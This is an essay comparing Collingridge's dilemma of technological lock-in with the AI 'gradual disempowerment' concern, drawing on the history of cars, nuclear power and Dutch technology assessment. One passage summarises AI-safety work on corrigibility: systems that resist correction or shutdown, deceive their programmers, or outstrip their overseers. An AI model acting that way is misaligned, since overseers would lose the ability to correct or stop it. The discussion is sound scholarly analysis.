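# The Collingridge dilemma and gradual disempowerment: two sets of remedies for technological lock-in compared

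## The Collingridge dilemma, gradual disempowerment and how to compare their remedies

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem about when to control a technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is expensive and slow. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Government advisers on new technologies have proposed ways around it ever since.

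Gradual disempowerment is a much newer worry, which AI researchers named in 2025. They fear that people could lose their influence over economies, governments and cultures bit by bit, as AI systems take over work that these institutions used to need people for. Some of the remedies they propose look very similar to the older ones. It is less clear whether they add anything to what the older tradition already recommended.

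### Too little knowledge, then too little power

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the standard wording from page 19 of Collingridge's book. In a technology's early stages, nobody knows enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it, "but by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". People tend to lack knowledge of the harms early on, and to lack the power to make changes once they have that knowledge. Either problem would be manageable alone, because people could act early if they could foresee the harms, or wait if late changes were easy.

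Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find three assumptions in this picture, about time, about knowledge, and about who has the power to act. They also complain that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". The complaint is fair, and the motor car shows why it matters.

On 20 July 1908 members of the British House of Commons questioned John Burns, the minister responsible for local government, about cars. According to Hansard (1908), the official record of debates, they complained about speed, dust and damage to the road surface. Harold Cox wanted to ban from the public highway any motor vehicle that could do more than fifteen miles an hour on the level. Cathcart Wason wanted to warn manufacturers that, after a certain day, no car able to exceed twenty would be registered. Another member asked for compulsory governors,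 devices that hold an engine below a set speed. Burns refused. A Royal Commission had examined mechanical limits in detail and rejected them, and Burns, an engineer, knew how people could tamper with governors. But local authorities had made sixty-nine applications for local limits, one of them for two miles an hour, and Burns had granted most of them.

The Royal Commission had reported in 1906. Its most striking recommendations, according to *No Speed Limit for Motor Cars*, a newspaper summary of the time, were to abolish the twenty-mile limit for light cars and to raise taxes on motoring to pay for better roads. It was stricter with lorries. *Royal conclusions*, Cunnane's look back at a century of transport law, notes that the Commission proposed a limit of five miles an hour for vehicles of two to three tons on hard tyres.

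*Locked into the car* (2018), from the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), lists congestion, accidents, sedentary lives and the land taken up by roads and parking among the consequences of cars. In the United States, road deaths peaked in the 1970s at an average of more than 50,000 a year, according to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology. Some of this was visible in 1908, since everyone knew that a car could kill a pedestrian. But members argued mostly about speed and dust, and one in the July exchange thought the bicycle was more dangerous than the car. Burns mentioned congested streets only as places where local authorities wanted lower speed limits, and nobody mentioned how towns might spread.

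So far the car fits the dilemma well, but it fits less neatly on the question of power. In 1908 Watt, one of the Glasgow members, already assumed that "it is impossible to do away with motor cars entirely", and asked Burns to have the roads tarred instead. If Watt was right, it was too late to do without cars long before anyone knew most of the reasons for wanting to. Yet speed limits, taxes and the design of the vehicles could still be decided. Some decisions about a technology close decades before others, so it does not pass from "early" to "late" all at once.

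Late control partly succeeded. American road deaths fell from their peak until the end of the century even though people drove more and more, and *Issues in Science and Technology* credits better technology and pressure from safety campaigners. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015) quotes Collingridge more fully, as calling control difficult "and not rarely impossible". Road safety was difficult but possible to improve. Campaigners made cars less deadly over decades, but did not make people less dependent on them.

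### Entrenchment

By then the car had become entrenched, or locked in. Other technologies, habits and interests had adapted to it, so changing it had become expensive. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009), a paper on industrial policy, lists the material investments, infrastructure, institutional commitments, routines and user habits that grow up around a technology. It gives the stock example of the QWERTY keyboard, a layout for mechanical typewriters that is still used on computers. Liebert and Schmidt stress that technologies come to depend on one another, and compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track.

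Most of the expense and time involved in giving up a technology comes from changing what people have arranged around it. Anyone can scrap a car in an afternoon, but its owner may live a long way from work, and a shop may depend on customers who can reach it only by car. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds that users have grown accustomed to the technology and built social practices around it, and may not accept the change. Collingridge wrote in the book's preface, as *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* quotes it, of a technology becoming "so much part of the whole economic and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely difficult.

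Technologies can be more or less entrenched, and useful ones become entrenched as well as harmful ones. Collingridge did not think entrenchment was inevitable. He recommended choosing corrigible technologies, meaning ones that let people discover a mistake and undo it quickly and cheaply.

### Technology assessment

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's social effects, meant to inform decisions about it. It began as expert advice to legislatures. The United States Congress authorised an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and first funded it in the fiscal year 1974. The office analysed complicated scientific and technical questions for members and committees, and other countries copied the model. It closed in 1995, after Republicans had won control of both houses of Congress and withdrawn its funding, calling it wasteful. Technology assessment had other critics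 too. Lecture slides from the Dutch technical university TU Delft (2010) list several criticisms of its classical form: it is deterministic, nobody can prove its claims to be objective, and it identifies problems only once they exist. The last criticism applies the Collingridge dilemma to assessment itself. Some practitioners responded by joining engineers during the design process (constructive technology assessment), and others by asking lay citizens to question the experts and reach their own judgement (participatory technology assessment).

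### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment, a term from a 2025 paper of the same name, is the loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces the human participation they depend on. Institutions listen to people partly because employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and some degree of consent, and businesses need customers. These needs, along with rights that courts will enforce, give people human leverage, the power to make institutions respond to them. An institution that can get its work and its income from AI has less need to respond. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone seizing power. Each replacement may be sensible for the firm or ministry that makes it, and the people affected may even welcome it at the time. The worry is that the replacements together could leave people unable to do anything if they came to regret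 them.

### How AI papers use Collingridge

Recent papers on AI often cite Collingridge, but usually for the problem he described rather than his remedies. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, list the dilemma among the difficulties of regulating new technology, alongside the "pacing problem", which is that law changes more slowly than the things it regulates. They then offer a tool for scoring AI bills by how much weight they give to goals such as national security or civil rights. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* treats the dilemma as a timing problem and faults it for not explaining why the knowledge is missing. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) does mention a remedy, keeping regulation flexible enough to follow what people learn. This is in the spirit of Collingridge, but he wanted the technology to be flexible as well as the rules.

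In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) point out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome and favoured arrangements that adapt to new evidence. They find such arrangements in the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, particularly in its regulatory sandboxes, where developers test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The authorities can suspend or end a test if it reveals serious risks to health, safety or rights. Collingridge would probably have approved, since stopping is still easy at that stage.

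Four papers are too few to generalise from, but there is better evidence from research on "responsible innovation", a neighbouring field that tries to make science and industry more responsive to the public. Genus and Stirling reviewed that literature and found that it often cites Collingridge without engaging deeply with his work, and that it neglects many of his remedies. Their review predates the current wave of AI policy papers. Stilgoe, writing about geoengineering, repeats Liebert and Schmidt's complaint that people remember Collingridge more for describing the dilemma than for looking for ways to govern despite it.

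The habit has two bad effects. A reader who meets the problem without the remedies may well conclude that nothing can be done, and Liebert and Schmidt warn that such pessimism supports technological determinism, the view that technology takes its own course whatever people decide. The habit also leads to mistaken claims of novelty, because someone who knows only the problem and works out a remedy will reasonably think the remedy is new.

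### Three questions for each AI proposal

A proposal from the disempowerment literature may therefore be an old remedy that its authors arrived at independently, or it may be something that technology assessors would never have suggested. Three questions help to tell which:

- (a) Does it diagnose a different problem?
- (b) Would it lead to a different action in the same situation?
- (c) Does it protect something different?

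Question (b) matters most, because the answer to the other two can be yes while a government still gets exactly the advice it has had since 1980. Suppose that in 1908 two members of parliament both want a limit of twenty miles an hour, one because of the dust and the other because cars run people over. They diagnose different problems and want to protect different things, but they vote the same way and give a minister the same recommendation. If the roads are then tarred, as Watt proposed, the member who was worried about dust no longer has a reason to want the limit, while the member who was worried about pedestrians wants it as much as before. Their recommendations differ only after that change. Anyone who claims that a new reason for an old policy amounts to a new policy should be able to describe a realistic situation in which the old reason has lapsed and the new one still applies.

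Likewise, a new tool changes the recommendation when it lets people do something they could not sensibly have attempted without it. A governor on the engine and a constable with a stopwatch are two ways to enforce the same speed limit. Burns doubted that the governor would work, which is a good reason to prefer the constable, but the choice does not change how fast anyone may drive. A reliable governor would change the recommendation if it made speed limits practical on country roads where no constable ever stood. Similarly, advice to do next year what technology assessors would do in five years is the same advice with an earlier date, unless the action will no longer be possible in five years.

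Question (a) is harder than it looks, because the dilemma already covers people who know about a harm but find it too expensive to stop. If an AI proposal is about a service that has become expensive to change, it is about entrenchment, even if it is described in other terms. The diagnosis is different if change is blocked because the people asking for it no longer have any influence over those who could make it. The two problems may be difficult to separate in practice, since an organisation that has reorganised around an AI system has often also stopped needing the staff who would have objected.

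As for (c), technology assessment mainly protects a society's ability to change its mind about a technology. Researchers who worry about disempowerment want to protect human leverage, even from an AI system that made no mistakes and that nobody regretted buying. These aims overlap, because Collingridge wanted to do more than avoid mistakes. Genus and Stirling describe his work as an attempt to give more say over technology to people whom decision-makers usually leave out, at the expense of established interests. They also criticise him for never explaining how those people would get their say against more powerful opponents. A proposal that only promises people "influence" over AI therefore does not go beyond what Collingridge wanted. To do so, it would have to explain at least part of how people would gain that influence against such opponents, or protect a kind of influence that has nothing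 to do with correcting the technology.

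## Collingridge's rules for choosing technologies that can be corrected

Collingridge assumed that people will often choose the wrong technologies, and he looked for ways to make their mistakes matter less. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the argument from Collingridge's books of 1980 and 1982, and reports that Collingridge thought attempts to escape the dilemma by improving forecasting were bound to fail. Most earlier attempts had taken this approach, so that governments could act while a technology was still easy to change.

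### Deciding under ignorance

The forecasting approach has a respectable basis in Bayesian decision theory. A person lists the possible outcomes of each choice, gives each outcome a probability and a value, multiplies the two, adds up the results for each choice and picks the one with the highest total. This works well for someone insuring a warehouse, because insurers have long records of warehouse fires. It would not have helped John Burns in 1908, because nobody can give a probability to an outcome they haven't thought of. Croy mentions air pollution and lead in petrol among the effects of cars that nobody could then anticipate.

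Decision theorists call the warehouse case a decision under risk. Collingridge thought that choices about new technologies are decisions under ignorance, in which people do not know all the possible future states of the world, let alone how likely each one is. According to Genus and Stirling, he considered it deeply misleading to represent that ignorance with a single probability. A 5% estimate does not show whether it is based on a century of fire records or a guess.

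Collingridge took his approach to decisions from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove a theory, only test it and discard it if it fails. He argued that nobody can show in advance that a decision is right, so a sensible decision-maker keeps looking for signs that it was wrong and stays able to respond. He used the term "justificationism" for the opposing view that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it. Genus and Stirling point out that this view pressures officials to play down their doubts, which makes mistakes harder to find later.

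William Clark shared Collingridge's doubts about probabilities. In a historical study from the same period for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, he argued that managing risk had generally not depended on getting the probabilities right. These problems were also political and procedural, he said, and included how a society collects and uses knowledge.

### Three versions of one rule

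Collingridge's advice for deciding under ignorance comes in three versions, which he considered equivalent.

- Make corrigible decisions. Besides being quick and cheap to find and undo, a mistake does little damage in the meantime.
- Choose controllable systems. The people running the system can respond to an error in a short time, and they lose little performance while they do so.
- Keep options open. Several technical alternatives remain available, so that nobody has to rely on one.

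Genus and Stirling distinguish slightly between corrigibility and controllability. On their reading, corrigibility covers only how easily people can fix particular errors, while controllability also covers how effectively and cheaply they can change the direction in which a technology develops. A city could repair every fault in its tram network within a day and still be unable to stop extending the network. The difference matters for AI because a supplier may fix each error promptly while its customers have no say over what it builds next.

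AI safety researchers have since given the word "corrigibility" a different meaning. Robert Miles suggested the word to them in May 2014, in its dictionary sense of being capable of correction. That October, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented it as a new problem area in an announcement, *New paper* (2014). Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. It must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures or report them, and any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

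Later papers keep the core of this but disagree on the details. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) requires that an agent never seek to press its own shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that requirement, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down. Corrigibility is hardest to secure in a system more capable than the people correcting it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls corrigibility paradoxical in such a system, because the system would have to accept constraints it could overcome.

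Soares and colleagues considered the AI of 2015 correctable because programmers who found a bug could stop the system and change it. Collingridge would have wanted to know what happens after they stop it. A benefits office might have a perfectly obedient program but be unable to stop using it, because it no longer employs anyone who could assess the claims. Its decision to rely on the program would not be corrigible in Collingridge's sense, even though the program would be corrigible in the AI researchers' sense.

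### What makes a mistake expensive

Croy identifies several factors that determine how corrigible a decision is, including the cost of monitoring. By monitoring, Collingridge meant continuously scrutinizing a decision's real consequences to find errors, which is broader than checking whether a technology does its job. For example, a ministry that counts only how many claims a new system processes in a day won't find out about the people who have given up claiming.

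Another is the error cost, the damage a mistake does until it is corrected, which grows with the time correction takes. The last is the control cost, the cost of applying the remedy once people have decided to act. Genus and Stirling report a rule of thumb that when the control cost isn't known in advance, options with low fixed costs are preferable, because less money is lost if the decision proves mistaken.

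Collingridge admitted that corrigibility is expensive. He wrote that it usually has to be "paid for by high control costs", but a few pages earlier he had used "control cost" to mean the cost of the remedy, which he wanted to keep low. People pay for flexibility beforehand, whether or not anything goes wrong, usually by giving up some economies of scale. They pay the control cost, in the earlier sense, only if they have made a mistake.

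Collingridge calls a technology insensitive to error if being wrong makes little difference to the final pay-off. People find the mistake soon, and the wrong choice turns out only slightly worse than the right one would have been. For example, someone who buys ten small generators and needs only eight has wasted the price of two, but someone who builds one enormous power station and needs only part of it can't limit the waste so easily.

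Collingridge listed four features that make a technology inflexible. A long lead time means people must commit years before they can learn anything from using the technology. Large units prevent them from trying it on a small scale first. Capital intensity means they have spent most of the money before they learn how well it works. Specialised infrastructure is worth little if they change course. He applied the list to nuclear power, high-rise flats built from prefabricated parts, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle.

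Nuclear power was Collingridge's main example of an inflexible technology, and it still fits. Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant under construction in southwest England, will take at least 13 years to build and run £17 billion over budget, according to Works in Progress' *Why British nuclear flopped*. *Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000) examines THORP, a British plant for reprocessing used nuclear fuel, and concludes that policymakers should give much more attention to keeping infrastructure reversible and adaptable. Collingridge had gone further in *Technology in the Policy Process*, his 1983 book on nuclear power. He wanted governments to end research on the breeder reactor, which he judged even less flexible than ordinary reactors.

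Features such as lead time, however, depend on the design, the builder and the regulator as well as the technology. Works in Progress also notes that, up to 1965, Britain approved nuclear stations in months and regularly built them in under five years. Governments may even want some of the features Collingridge warned against, since a few very large stations are easier to control centrally than thousands of small generators.

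Collingridge's four signs of inflexibility fit AI badly. The data centres that run large models are big, expensive and specialised, but an office can rent a model by the month and start using it within weeks, which the four signs would class as a flexible choice. The office can still become dependent on the model by letting staff go and rewriting its procedures. Collingridge's account of entrenchment covers this dependence, but it can't be detected from the four signs. They are clues drawn from physical infrastructure, and anyone applying them to software also needs to look at the organisation using it.

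### The hedging circle

Collingridge's best example of how inflexibility can reinforce itself came from energy planning. A planner must order power stations many years ahead without knowing how much electricity people will want. Ordering too little would mean power cuts, for which everyone would blame the planner, while ordering too much seems merely wasteful. So the planner assumes generous growth and orders large stations to meet it. When the stations open, electricity is plentiful, consumers get used to it, and demand rises to meet the supply. The forecast now appears to have been correct, and the planner uses the same method next time.

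Collingridge called this the hedging circle. Each order is a hedge against shortage, and the planner counts only a failure to meet the forecast as an error. Another large station therefore looks safer than insulation or a set of small local generators, even though it is the hardest of these to undo. The extra supply then helps create the demand that was forecast, so the evidence that could show the order was a mistake never appears.

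More variety in supply would break the circle, but better forecasts would not, because the forecasts help to bring about what they predict. A planner who can add a small plant in two years does not need to guess what people will want in fifteen years, and loses little if a guess is wrong.

### Competition, experts and small steps

Flexibility helps only if someone is willing to admit a mistake. Collingridge thought that competition between firms or countries makes this less likely. Rivals can become so sure that one technology is the future that they compete only to improve it and stop looking at alternatives. Croy, by contrast, argues that it can be reasonable to give up flexibility for speed, as in a race to the moon or a search for a cure for AIDS. Both can be right, because a competitor may have good reason to hurry even when hurrying leaves all the competitors with a technology that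 none of them can easily abandon.

The other obstacle was dogmatism among experts. Collingridge complained that experts tend to be too optimistic, too narrowly technical, and too attentive to the large organisations and governments that commission their work. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Because he dominated the field, there were few others to notice the mistake. Unequal funding and official secrecy rules have a similar effect.

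Collingridge expected experts to disagree and did not ask for more neutral ones. He saw nothing wrong with scientists arguing for a side, as long as others could criticise them. He also wanted the debate to continue after a technology was in use, for as long as anyone could still learn from it.

Collingridge borrowed incrementalism from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who recommended relatively small changes, made by interested parties who keep adjusting to one another. Collingridge wanted the groups involved to share power and each to have a veto. He concluded that people should avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps. Genus and Stirling take this to imply also that governments should be wary of picking winners or subsidising a favoured technology, and should work to keep alternatives available.

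A veto is much stronger than the consultation that many governments offer. But Collingridge did not say how to decide who counts as affected, or how weaker groups would obtain a veto. Even small steps can add up to a change that nobody can undo. Genus and Stirling see a further difficulty with problems such as climate change, which seem to need large changes quickly. They suggest that many small changes may sometimes add up to a radical one, but accept that the tension remains.

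### A benefits office

An invented example shows how the costs are related. The managers of a government office that pays disability benefits are considering an AI system to assess claims. They can replace all the caseworkers at once, or automate in phases and keep enough caseworkers to check the results and resume assessing claims if necessary. They are looking five years ahead, and one possible mistake is that the system wrongly refuses benefits to many people.

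| | Replace all caseworkers | Automate in phases |
|---|---|---|
| Saving each year | £20m | £12m |
| Time before a mistake is undone | 3 years | 6 months |
| Harm each year until then | £30m | £18m |
| Cost of reversal | £60m | £3m |
| Five-year result if the decision is right | £100m | £60m |
| Five-year result if it is mistaken | −£90m | −£6m |

If full replacement is a mistake, the office saves £60 million over three years, does £90 million of harm and pays £60 million to rehire and train staff, a net loss of £90 million. If phasing is a mistake, the office saves £6 million over six months, does £9 million of harm and pays £3 million to reverse the change, a net loss of £6 million. In both cases the office then goes back to its old methods and saves nothing more.

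The flexibility of phasing costs the office £8 million a year in lost savings, or £40 million over five years if all goes well. Let *p* be the chance that automating is a mistake. On average, full replacement then yields 100 − 190*p* million pounds and phasing yields 60 − 66*p* million. The office should therefore phase if *p* is higher than 40/124, or about 32%.

This example also illustrates what Collingridge meant by insensitivity to error. Being wrong costs the office £190 million under full replacement and £66 million under phasing. If the managers were too hopeful about phasing and needed two years to undo a mistake, the loss would grow from £6 million to £15 million, but the break-even point would rise only to about 35%. Slow correction barely affects the choice because the phased plan loses so little each year while it is going wrong.

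### Can anyone price flexibility in advance?

Croy's main objection is that Collingridge gave up prediction and then offered advice that depends on it. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can spend everything on finding and correcting errors, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on it, which requires estimating the monitoring cost, the error cost and the correction time. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. According to Croy, the advice to take the most corrigible path is therefore useless in particular cases, especially early on, when it matters most.

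The benefits office example seems to support him, since the calculation used a probability and a figure for harm that the managers might be unable to know. Collingridge had already given an answer in his 1982 book. He compared a decision-maker to someone steering a system through an environment that nobody can predict. This person cannot choose between two systems by comparing their pay-offs, because the pay-offs depend on the environment. But he wrote that flexibility is "to be judged from the system itself", without information about how the system will fare.

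This is right for part of the table. The managers can work out the cost of reversal from contracts, redundancy terms and the time it takes to train a caseworker, without knowing what might go wrong. They can therefore tell that a plan costing £3 million to reverse is more flexible than one costing £60 million. The time needed for correction is harder to estimate. Rehiring takes the same time whatever the mistake, but someone has to notice the mistake first, and how long that takes depends on the kind of mistake. Appeals will reveal a wave of wrongful refusals within weeks, while a small bias against claimants with a rare illness might go unnoticed for years.

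The managers cannot use the system to work out whether its flexibility is worth £8 million a year. This is the basis of Croy's reply to Collingridge. He says that people develop technologies to get benefits that exceed the costs, and that only some knowledge of the likely mistakes can justify paying to guard against them. The mistakes might be rare or trivial. If a mistake in the office did no harm beyond the cost of reversing it, full replacement would be the better choice unless the chance of a mistake was above 93%.

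Still, Croy asks for more accuracy than the office needs. Its managers only need to know whether the chance of a mistake is above or below about a third. If the harm under both plans is half what they estimated, that threshold rises to about 48%, and if it is twice what they estimated, the threshold falls to about 20%. A manager who has seen half of similar offices regret automating has enough information to decide in all three cases, because 50% is above each threshold.

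If the managers could say only that the chance was somewhere between 5% and 70%, these calculations would not settle whether to phase. Collingridge would presumably have them phase anyway, because that limits the worst loss to £6 million instead of £90 million. Many people would agree, but this is a judgement about how much to fear the worst case, and studying the system further will not show that it is correct. Croy thinks that complete ignorance gives no reason to prefer any path, so people might as well choose at random or spread their money over all the options they know.

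But he considers such cases unusual. An electric car in 1990 was in some sense a new technology, but people knew far more about its likely effects than anyone had known about those of the petrol car in 1908. For most technologies, knowledge of the effects falls between complete ignorance and reliable forecasting. Croy proposes that developers of these technologies always include some corrigible options among those they pursue, whereas Collingridge wanted all the options to be corrigible. *Shaping the Future*, an article in Scientific American, shows that policy analysts were also drawn to flexibility when there was too much uncertainty for cost-benefit analysis to work. It warns that people facing such uncertainty often do nothing, or take steps that make the long-term outlook worse.

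Croy also objects to the advice to keep options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is always practically infinite, so counting them makes no sense. People want to keep the desirable options, which they can recognise only if they can predict something. This is a good objection to the slogan but a weaker one to the practice. The managers can see that they may want to go back to caseworkers without counting every possible future, since they use caseworkers now.

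The rules may also exclude too many technologies. Liebert and Schmidt observe in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that if people took his criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether. Any useful technology will attract users who come to depend on it. Collingridge's view of the breeder reactor suggests that he was willing to reject some technologies outright. But he also admitted that flexibility has drawbacks, which leaves room for cases where those drawbacks are too great.

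Croy applied the rules to computers in education, where developers faced a choice similar to that of the benefits office. They could build expert systems, which make decisions in place of teachers, or decision support systems, which give teachers better information. Croy favoured decision support as more corrigible, because teachers adapt to new situations and can learn from a single case. He said this advantage would hold unless computers came to rival or exceed people's capacity for judgement and learning.

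That condition makes his argument a useful test for the newer AI proposals. If an AI system assesses claims better than any caseworker and adapts as quickly, Croy's reason for keeping people in charge no longer applies. Collingridge's reason still applies as long as the office might need to reverse its decision and would find that expensive. If the office could also replace the system cheaply, the only remaining reason would be to preserve human leverage.

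### Forty years of managing risk

Collingridge based his case on technologies of the 1960s and 1970s, above all nuclear power, pollution and cars. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, reviewed the next four decades in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, written in about 2016, and found that industrial democracies had controlled many risks well despite the dilemma. Both halves of the dilemma vary in severity from case to case, and people have often managed the risks when one half was mild.

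Regulators did best when a technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. Engineers may not know what a new factory process will lead to, but they can measure what comes out of the chimney, and chemists already know what sulphur does to lungs and lakes. Even so, regulators usually acted late. Parson notes that people put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. Regulators eventually controlled the pollution because the case for doing so grew stronger as pollution increased and the remedies became cheaper. He adds that such late control works only if the environment can tolerate the delay, and would fail if an ecosystem collapsed suddenly before anyone had acted.

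Nuclear power and civil aviation succeeded for nearly the opposite reason. Their worst accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so experts cannot calculate the risks well or learn much from experience. But designers can build in several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of competent organisations run the equipment and share what they learn. Hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules for reactors or airliners in principle, because everyone can picture the accidents that could happen without them. Parson calls this embedded precaution.

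He knows that many readers will object to calling nuclear power a success, so he counts the deaths. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Projected public deaths from radiation after Fukushima in 2011 also round to zero, although the evacuation killed about fifty ill and elderly people. Chernobyl, in 1986, killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident, and he uses an estimate of about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010, more than three times his total for Chernobyl.

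Parson cautions that a few decades of such counts may be too short a record to judge a risk of rare disasters. He also excludes two nuclear problems from the success: the disposal of high-level waste in countries without a sound plan for it, and the diversion of material to weapons.

Collingridge and Parson can agree on the facts about nuclear power and still disagree about it, because Parson asks how many people it has harmed, while Collingridge asked how much it costs to change course after a mistake. Hinkley Point C suggests that changing course is still very expensive. The extra layers of safety protection may even have reduced the flexibility Collingridge wanted by making reactors slower and more expensive to build. A technology can be very safe and still be too expensive for a country to abandon. Similarly, proof that an AI system rarely makes serious errors would not show that anyone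 could stop using it.

Parson's last group of possible successes concerns research that some experts feared might end in global catastrophe. In the 1970s, scientists paused experiments on recombining DNA while they assessed the danger, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules. Before running new particle colliders, physicists examined whether the machines might destroy the Earth. When Parson wrote, an American moratorium on funding work to make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily among mammals was still in force. Public funding and small, close-knit groups of researchers made control easier in each case, but so little was known that he cannot rule out luck.

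Other risks stayed hard to manage, including some that involved a kind of harm nobody had recognised before. CFC refrigerants seemed harmless until chemists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer, and by then industry was using them on a large scale. Much the same happened with smog from car exhausts and with pesticides that build up in animals' bodies. Regulators controlled these risks to varying degrees, but more slowly and with more conflict, because real scientific doubt became mixed up with objections from the industries concerned.

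Risks that depended on how people reacted to a technology were also difficult. Parson's examples include the effect of smartphones on driving and on teenagers. Engineers cannot predict such effects by examining the device, and controlling them requires controlling how millions of people use it, which is hard to enforce and often interferes with their freedom. The benefits office has risks of both kinds. Its managers know what a wrongly refused claim looks like and can count appeals. They know much less about how claimants, doctors and ministers will behave once no person decides claims.

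For the harder cases, Parson recommends acting earlier and with less knowledge than regulators usually want. He would allow some restrictions on research itself, and would make all such controls easy to tighten or loosen as people learn more. He and Collingridge agree on this, although Parson applies flexibility more to the rules than to the technology. But Parson would give more authority to technically competent bodies, which he acknowledges would take some away from democratic processes. Collingridge distrusted experts who worked for powerful organisations and wanted the affected groups to have a veto. Anyone who fears that people are losing influence over their institutions has reason to prefer Collingridge's arrangement, even if Parson's would work faster.

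Parson puts AI in a last group of hard cases, along with synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Each term covers so many different activities that a law regulating the whole category may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Collingridge's rules have the same problem if people apply them to AI as a whole, because nobody can say what it would cost to reverse, whereas the managers of a benefits office can at least estimate the cost of bringing back their caseworkers.

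## Constructive technology assessment in the Netherlands

Collingridge's rules are for people choosing between technologies. But by the time a ministry compares two systems, engineers have usually settled most of the design. In the 1980s the Dutch government tried to involve other people earlier, while they could still influence the design.

### From judging technologies to designing them

In conventional technology assessment, experts predicted a technology's effects, often with complex models. In a 1984 memorandum, the Dutch government called for a new kind that would help people work out what they needed from technology and would inform decisions throughout its development. Two years later it founded the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA). Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, describes how people disagreed over whom technology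 assessment should serve. Some wanted it to advise ministries and Parliament, some wanted public debates, and some wanted it to influence the technology directly. This last aim led to constructive technology assessment, in which users, critics and regulators take part in the design.

Johan Schot, a historian of technology who helped develop this approach, complained that firms perfect a product before finding out whether people accept it. Car makers, for instance, invited drivers to "clinics" to try the latest model and fill in a questionnaire about comfort, speed and acceleration. Drivers therefore seemed to want only more of these, but nobody had asked them how else they might like to travel. Governments kept the two stages apart as well. Schot's encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment* describes how designers in laboratories could invent things without thinking about social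 effects, while regulators dealt with the harm afterwards.

Schot judges an exercise partly by what the participants learn. He calls it first-order learning when they learn to satisfy existing wishes better, and second-order learning when they come to question the wishes themselves. A car maker that fits softer seats after a customer clinic has achieved only first-order learning.

NOTA's early projects had some success. One, PRISMA, encouraged firms to adopt cleaner technologies. Some firms began to consider the environment when they designed products, and ministries shifted their support from filtering pollution to preventing it. But PRISMA increasingly concentrated on small, easy changes and did not lead to more radical designs worked out with users and environmental groups. After an evaluation in 1992, NOTA became the Rathenau Institute, with Parliament as its main client. The institute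 turned mostly to public debates and panels of lay citizens, and did much less of the constructive technology assessment it had helped to invent.

### Three strategies

Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, identify three general strategies: technology forcing, strategic niche management and "loci for alignment", which are places where developers can meet the people their work affects.

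In technology forcing, an authority demands a result that current products do not deliver, and leaves developers to work out how to achieve it. A law might require certain new houses to include renewable energy. Builders, solar panel makers and house buyers would then have to adjust to one another, even if they never met. Schot counts forcing as constructive assessment if the authority designs the demand well, because forcing then makes developers consider social effects while they are still designing. However, early in a technology's life, the authority often does not know what to demand.

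Strategic niche management temporarily protects a promising technology from full competition so that makers, users and regulators can experiment with it together. In the 1990s, French experimenters tested fleets of short-term rental cars under the names Praxitèle and TULIP. Before a city comes to rely on shared cars, a trial like this can show how people use them and what rules are needed. It can also give people an interest in continuing it, so the organisers need to decide beforehand what results would make them stop.

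The Dutch Sustainable Technology Programme, which began in 1993, provides an example of a meeting place. Its organisers wanted to know whether new protein foods could replace meat and so reduce pressure on the environment. Representatives of firms, universities, supermarkets, ministries, consumers and environmental groups met three times and agreed on minimum standards for meat substitutes. The developers discovered they had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and several firms and universities started new research. Schot considers this a success, but only of first-order learning, since the participants never discussed what people value in food. The later research was also done without such meetings.

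Meetings have less effect when the people who make the decisions stay away. In 1995, residents of Groningen devised several workable traffic systems for their city, but the traffic engineers did not attend. A year later, the government opened a long public discussion about whether Rotterdam needed a new harbour. Many senior officials and industry representatives withheld their comments until it was over, and 71% of the participants surveyed said citizens had little influence on the outcome. The government decided to build the harbour, but it also ordered studies of the consequences, which Schot thinks it would not have done without the discussion.

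### The nanotechnology workshops

In the 2000s, Dutch researchers in the national research programme NanoNed applied constructive assessment to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre. Te Kulve and Rip (2011) explain in *Constructing Productive Engagement* how they prepared for an early 2009 workshop on food packaging. Researchers were developing packaging with silver particles that kill microbes, and sensors that detect spoiled food. Critics worried about the silver's effects on the environment and the reliability of the sensors.

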